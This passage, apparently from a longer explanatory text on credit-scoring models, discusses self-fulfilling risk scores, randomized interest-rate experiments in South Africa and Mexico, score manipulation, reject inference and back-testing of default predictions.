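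This case is also broader than the deployment of a single model. Rajan and colleagues call it an instance of Lucas's critique, but the policy that changed was how an entire market financed its loans. A lender choosing between two scores in 2003 would not have caused that shift. Statistical models contributed to it, because investors used them to value loans from hard information, which left lenders little reason to collect any other kind. A distribution map could describe this only if θ included the pricing methods of all the investors, which no single lender could vary in an experiment.

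### Does a higher interest rate cause default?

In the self-fulfilling story from the first section, a high risk score leads to a high interest rate, which leads to a default. Ordinary loan records can't confirm that the higher rate causes the default, because lenders already charge risky borrowers more. Randomizing the advertised rates helps, but people who accept an expensive loan may already have been more likely to default.

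Karlan and Zinman (2009), in *Observing Unobservables*, separated these effects in South Africa. A lender that typically charged about 200 percent annual interest mailed loan offers at randomly chosen rates to 57,533 former clients with good repayment records. After a client applied and a loan officer approved the loan, a computer revealed the actual rate, which was lower than the one in the letter for 41 percent of clients. Some clients also learned that they would keep the low rate on later loans if they repaid on time.

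With invented default rates, the comparison works as follows:

| Rate in the letter | Rate on the contract | Default rate |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | 18% |
| High | Low | 15% |
| Low | Low | 14% |

Borrowers in the first two rows agreed to the same high rate, so the 3-point difference between them comes from the rate they paid. Borrowers in the last two rows paid the same rate, so the 1-point difference comes from who applied. Randomizing only the letters would have produced a 4-point difference without separating these two causes.

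Karlan and Zinman found strong evidence of moral hazard, meaning that borrowers put less effort into repaying when they had less to gain from it. They found weaker evidence that high-rate offers attracted riskier people. They roughly estimated that moral hazard caused perhaps 13 to 21 percent of defaults. That would be 2 or 3 percentage points of the usual default rate among the lender's repeat borrowers, which was about 15 percent.

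That estimate does not measure how much a given price increase raises default, because part of the evidence for moral hazard comes from the promise of cheap future loans, which gives borrowers a reason to repay without changing what they owe now. The participants were also unusual, since they had all repaid earlier loans well and only 8.7 percent of those who got a letter applied.

*Contract Terms, Employment Shocks, and Default in Credit Cards* (Castellanos, Jiménez-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment, in which a bank in Mexico randomly assigned annual interest rates of 15, 25, 35 or 45 percent to 144,000 holders of a card aimed at people with little or no credit history. About 19 percent of them defaulted during the experiment, which ran from March 2007 to May 2009. Cutting the rate from 45 to 15 percent lowered default by 2.5 percentage points.

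This was much less than experts had expected. Mexican central bank regulators had predicted an average fall of 8.6 points, and researchers on a forecasting platform had predicted 5. The lower interest rate had no effect on default among the newest borrowers, who had held the card for less than a year and defaulted at twice the rate of established ones.

The bank also varied the minimum monthly payment. Doubling it from 5 to 10 percent of the amount due raised default by 0.8 percentage points during the experiment, as expected if some people couldn't afford the higher payments. After the experiment, when everyone had the same minimum again, those who had faced the higher payments were 1 percentage point less likely to default, possibly because they had less debt. A lender that judged the policy after two years would have been wrong about whether it later raised or lowered default.

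Job loss increased defaults far more than either change did. Castellanos and colleagues matched cardholders to employment records and used mass layoffs to estimate the effect of losing a job through no fault of one's own. Losing a job raised the default rate by 7.6 percentage points over the next 18 months, about seven times the effect of the 30-point difference in interest rates over the same period.

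### How self-fulfilling is a credit score?

In the loan example, ε was the change in the default rate for each point of change in the forecast. We can calculate it from the Mexican result, where a 30-point change in the interest rate changed the default rate by 2.5 points, or 0.083 points per point of interest. If a lender adds 1 point of interest for each additional point of forecast default, ε is 0.083.

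That is less than half the ε of 0.2 used in the loan example. The offline test ranked the example's two models wrongly only when ε was above 0.125, so it would rank them correctly here. The model with the lowest offline loss would have a deployed loss of 0.203, compared with 0.202 for the best possible model. The ranking would reverse if the lender added more than 1.5 points of interest for each point of forecast default. A lender that recovers nothing from defaulters needs to add only about half a point a year for each point of two-year default risk to cover its extra losses.

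The example of a town where forecasts of 10 and 60 percent both come true looks much less plausible given these figures. It assumed that, over part of the range, each additional percentage point of forecast default raised actual default by 2.5 points. To produce that effect at the Mexican rate of response, the lender would have to raise the interest rate by 30 points for each additional point of forecast default.

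For most cardholders, a forecast of higher default risk therefore raises default when the lender responds by charging more interest, but the effect is weak. If a forecast was 10 percentage points too high and the lender added 10 percentage points of interest, default would rise by less than 1 percentage point. The experiment found no such effect for the newest borrowers.

The effect could be stronger for larger loans. Castellanos and colleagues estimate that losing 1,000 pesos over 18 months raises default by 0.36 to 0.51 percentage points, whether the cause is a higher interest rate, a higher minimum payment or a lost job. They conclude that the interest rate had little effect on default because it barely changed cardholders' cash flow. If the same relation held for a larger loan, and a worse score cost the borrower 10,000 pesos over 18 months, default would rise by about 4 or 5 points.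 That extrapolation goes well beyond the experiment, and a mortgage borrower who could lose her home might respond differently.

A lender can also respond to a bad score by refusing the loan or cutting a credit limit. These experiments varied the terms for people who already had credit, so they don't show what refusal does to someone's finances.

### Borrowers who learn their scores

A borrower may change her behavior simply because she has seen her score. Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman (2021), in *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?*, tested this with more than 400,000 people with student loans. A randomly chosen group received messages saying they could look up their FICO score. This group made fewer late payments than the others, and their scores rose.

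Paying on time to raise a credit score is closer to improvement than to gaming. Late payments lower the score, but they are also one of the problems lenders want to predict. Someone who starts paying on time gets a better score and causes her lenders fewer problems, so the score may remain about as accurate as before.

A statistically significant effect in such a large experiment can still be small. If the two groups were equal in size and 10 percent of people normally paid late, a difference of only 0.2 percentage points would be significant. Lenders were scoring both groups, but only one group got messages, so the experiment measured the effect of drawing attention to a score, which is just part of the effect of having a scoring system.

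### Buying a place on a stranger's card

Some borrowers raise their scores without becoming more likely to repay. A cardholder can usually add another person to the account as an authorized user, and the account's history may then appear on that person's credit report. Parents do this to help their children build a credit history, and some companies arrange it between strangers for a fee. The buyer benefits from years of someone else's on-time payments and often never uses the card.

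The damage to a lender's model depends on how many borrowers pay to raise their scores without becoming more likely to repay. Suppose 4 percent of borrowers with a score of 700 normally default, compared with 16 percent of those with a score of 600. If 5 percent of the applicants at 700 had raised their scores from 600 this way, the default rate at 700 would be 4.6 percent. A lender with 10,000 loans at that score would probably notice, because chance alone would rarely push the rate above 4.4 percent. A lender with 2,000 loans probably wouldn't, because chance alone could push the rate to 4.9 percent.

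Rajan and colleagues considered whether manipulated scores could explain the subprime errors. If a borrower raises her score only to get a loan, it should drop soon afterward, for example when a place she bought on someone else's credit account ends. For manipulation to explain their results, these drops would have to be more common among borrowers with low scores, for whom the model failed most. In a separate set of subprime loans, the drops were more common among borrowers with high scores, and equally common for loans with full and with little documentation.

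That makes manipulation an unlikely explanation for the pattern of errors, but it doesn't show how common manipulation was. A score can also fall after a borrower takes on a large new debt, and a high score has further to fall. The 2003 credit scores have no jump at 620, but that doesn't show that borrowers rarely bought places on accounts to raise their scores. A borrower who does this can't control her new score precisely and may end up well above a lender's cutoff.

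### Refused applicants

Everything so far concerns people who got credit. The missing outcomes of refused applicants also distort a lender's tests. Suppose a score sorts 1,000 applicants into three bands:

| Band | Applicants | Would default | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 500 | 10 | Approve |
| Medium risk | 300 | 30 | Approve |
| High risk | 200 | 60 | Refuse |

Among all 1,000 applicants, the score's AUC is 0.79. Among the 800 whom the lender approved, it is 0.70, because the lender rejected the people whom the score identified most successfully. The AUC of a rival score that wasn't used in the decisions isn't reduced in the same way, so comparing the two scores on approved loans tends to favor the rival.

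Reject inference is the lending industry's name for methods that fill in the missing outcomes. In the simplest version, a lender fits a model to its approved loans, predicts a default probability for each refused applicant, adds these predictions to the data as if they were outcomes, and refits. This adds no information, and with logistic regression the refitted model is the same as the first one. A test on the completed data is misleading because it counts agreement with the model's own predictions as accuracy.

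Some lenders assume instead that refused applicants are riskier than they look, and multiply these applicants' predicted default rates by a factor such as 1.5. In the example, this would raise the prediction for the high-risk band from 30 to 45 percent. The lender's records can't show whether 1.5 is the right factor, because they contain no outcomes for refused applicants.

The assumption that refused applicants resemble approved ones with the same features is often doubtful, because lenders may base decisions on information outside those features. The South African lender in Karlan and Zinman's experiment combined a central credit score with its loan officers' judgment and refused half of all new applicants, for reasons that included unconfirmed employment and suspected fraud. Officers also refused more than one in eight of the former clients who responded to the letters, all of whom had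 repaid earlier loans well.

Suppose 400 applicants look identical in the records. Loan officers approve 300, of whom 8 percent default. They refuse the other 100 because they suspect fraud, and 40 percent of these would have defaulted. Reject inference based on the records gives a default rate of 8 percent for all 400, but the true rate is 16 percent. The weighting estimators described earlier would make the same mistake. If the lender relied on the 8 percent figure and stopped using loan officers, its default rate in this group would double. Rajan and colleagues describe a similar error in the subprime market, where models fitted to carefully screened loans kept predicting low default rates after the screening had weakened.

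The alternative is to obtain real outcomes. A credit bureau's records may show how a refused applicant repaid a loan from another lender. Castellanos and colleagues used bureau records to follow the cardholders in their study across all of Mexico's formal lenders, so such matching is feasible on a large scale. But the other lender may have charged a different price or checked the applicant more carefully, and people whom every lender refused still have no outcome.

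A lender can also approve some applicants below its cutoff by lottery. If about 30 percent of them would default, roughly 320 loans are enough to estimate the rate to within 5 percentage points, and nearly 100 of those loans will default. The lender has to offer its usual terms. Making much smaller loans would limit its losses, but those loans may be easier to repay. It also has to include everyone below the cutoff in the lottery. If loan officers can still veto applicants they distrust, the sample will leave out the people whose outcomes are hardest to predict.

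### Back-testing

Lenders check a score in use by back-testing, or comparing its past predictions with what happened. In the usual method, called expected-versus-actual analysis, they add up the predicted default probabilities for a group of loans and compare the total with the number of defaults. If a model predicts 630 defaults and 1,000 occur, it has underpredicted by 37 percent.

The Basel Accords, the international standards for bank capital, require lenders to make this comparison when they use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. Kiefer and Mayock explain that lenders also depend on accurate default rates to set prices and set aside money for losses. American regulators' 2011 guidance treats errors in such models, and misuse of their results, as a risk that banks must manage.

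A back-test needs loans the model wasn't fitted to. Logistic regression always predicts the right total number of defaults for the loans it was fitted to, so a perfect match there is no evidence of accuracy. The share of loans a model classifies correctly is also a poor measure. If 10 percent of borrowers default, a model that predicts no defaults is right 90 percent of the time.

Lenders also check ranking with AUC and similar statistics, which can miss a calibration error. If a recession doubled every borrower's chance of default from a low level, the AUC would hardly change, even though the model would predict only half as many defaults as occurred. This might not matter to a lender that used the score only to choose the safest applicants, but one that used it to set prices or calculate capital could lose a lot of money.

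It is hard to decide when a prediction error is too large. If a model predicts a 5 percent default rate for 2,000 loans, the lender should expect 100 defaults, with a usual 95 percent range of 81 to 119. This range assumes that borrowers default independently, but a recession affects them all. Suppose the true rate is 4 percent in good years and 6 percent in bad ones. The number of defaults will then fall outside the range about half the time, even if the model correctly predicts the long-run average of 5 percent.

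One remedy is to include economic conditions in the model. Canals-Cerdá and Kerr (2015), in *Credit Risk Modeling in Segmented Portfolios*, examined models of credit card default and loss during the recession that began in 2007. They found that economic conditions affected high-risk and low-risk borrowers differently, and that models that left out this difference had large errors within risk groups. More complex models generally did no better than simple linear regression. Errors also depended heavily on which loans the researchers used to fit the model.

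Another remedy is to fit the model to data from both good and bad years. Kiefer and Mayock found that this generally made logistic regression more stable but did little for the random forest. Rajan and colleagues warn that a longer history can make predictions worse, because it mixes loans from before and after lenders changed their behavior. Both can be right, since data from an old recession are useful if another recession comes, even if data from carefully screened loans become misleading once lenders stop screening carefully.

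### Which effects back-testing catches

The subprime errors were large enough for a back-test to detect. By the end of 2003, the two-year outcomes for loans made in 2001 were complete, and a lender could have seen that 16 percent had defaulted, compared with the 12 percent predicted by the 1997–2000 model. With almost 130,000 loans, chance could not explain the difference. More than two thirds of the loans in the sample were made later, from 2004 to 2006.

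The test would have given a warning but not a reliable correction. Refitting the model each year still left an error of 15.1 points for 2006 loans. Even that figure is optimistic, because it assumes that a lender in 2006 already knew the two-year outcomes of 2005 loans, which were not complete until the end of 2007.

What a back-test on approved loans shows depends on the channel:

| What happened | What the back-test shows |
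|---|---|
| A higher price caused defaults | Extra defaults at first, then nothing once the lender refits the model at that price |
| Borrowers raised their scores without becoming safer | Extra defaults at those scores, if enough people did it |
| Borrowers became safer and their scores rose to match | Little or nothing |
| Riskier people applied, with the same features as before | Extra defaults |
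| Loan officers stopped collecting soft information | Extra defaults, mainly where there is little documentation |
| The economy weakened | Extra defaults, by different amounts in different risk groups |
| The lender refused people who would have repaid | Nothing |

Five of the seven rows can produce extra defaults, so a lender can learn little about the cause of an error from the total alone. Breaking the error down can help, as when the comparison by documentation gave Rajan and colleagues some evidence that lenders had changed, which the overall default rate could not provide. A lender that suspects manipulation can check whether the errors are concentrated among recent authorized users, and one that randomizes its prices can measure their effect directly.

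A lender's predictions can also pass a back-test while its interest rates cause avoidable defaults. If the Mexican bank had charged everyone 45 percent interest and predicted a 19 percent default rate, its predictions would have been about right. It would have had no reason to suspect that charging 15 percent would have prevented roughly 1 in 8 of those defaults.
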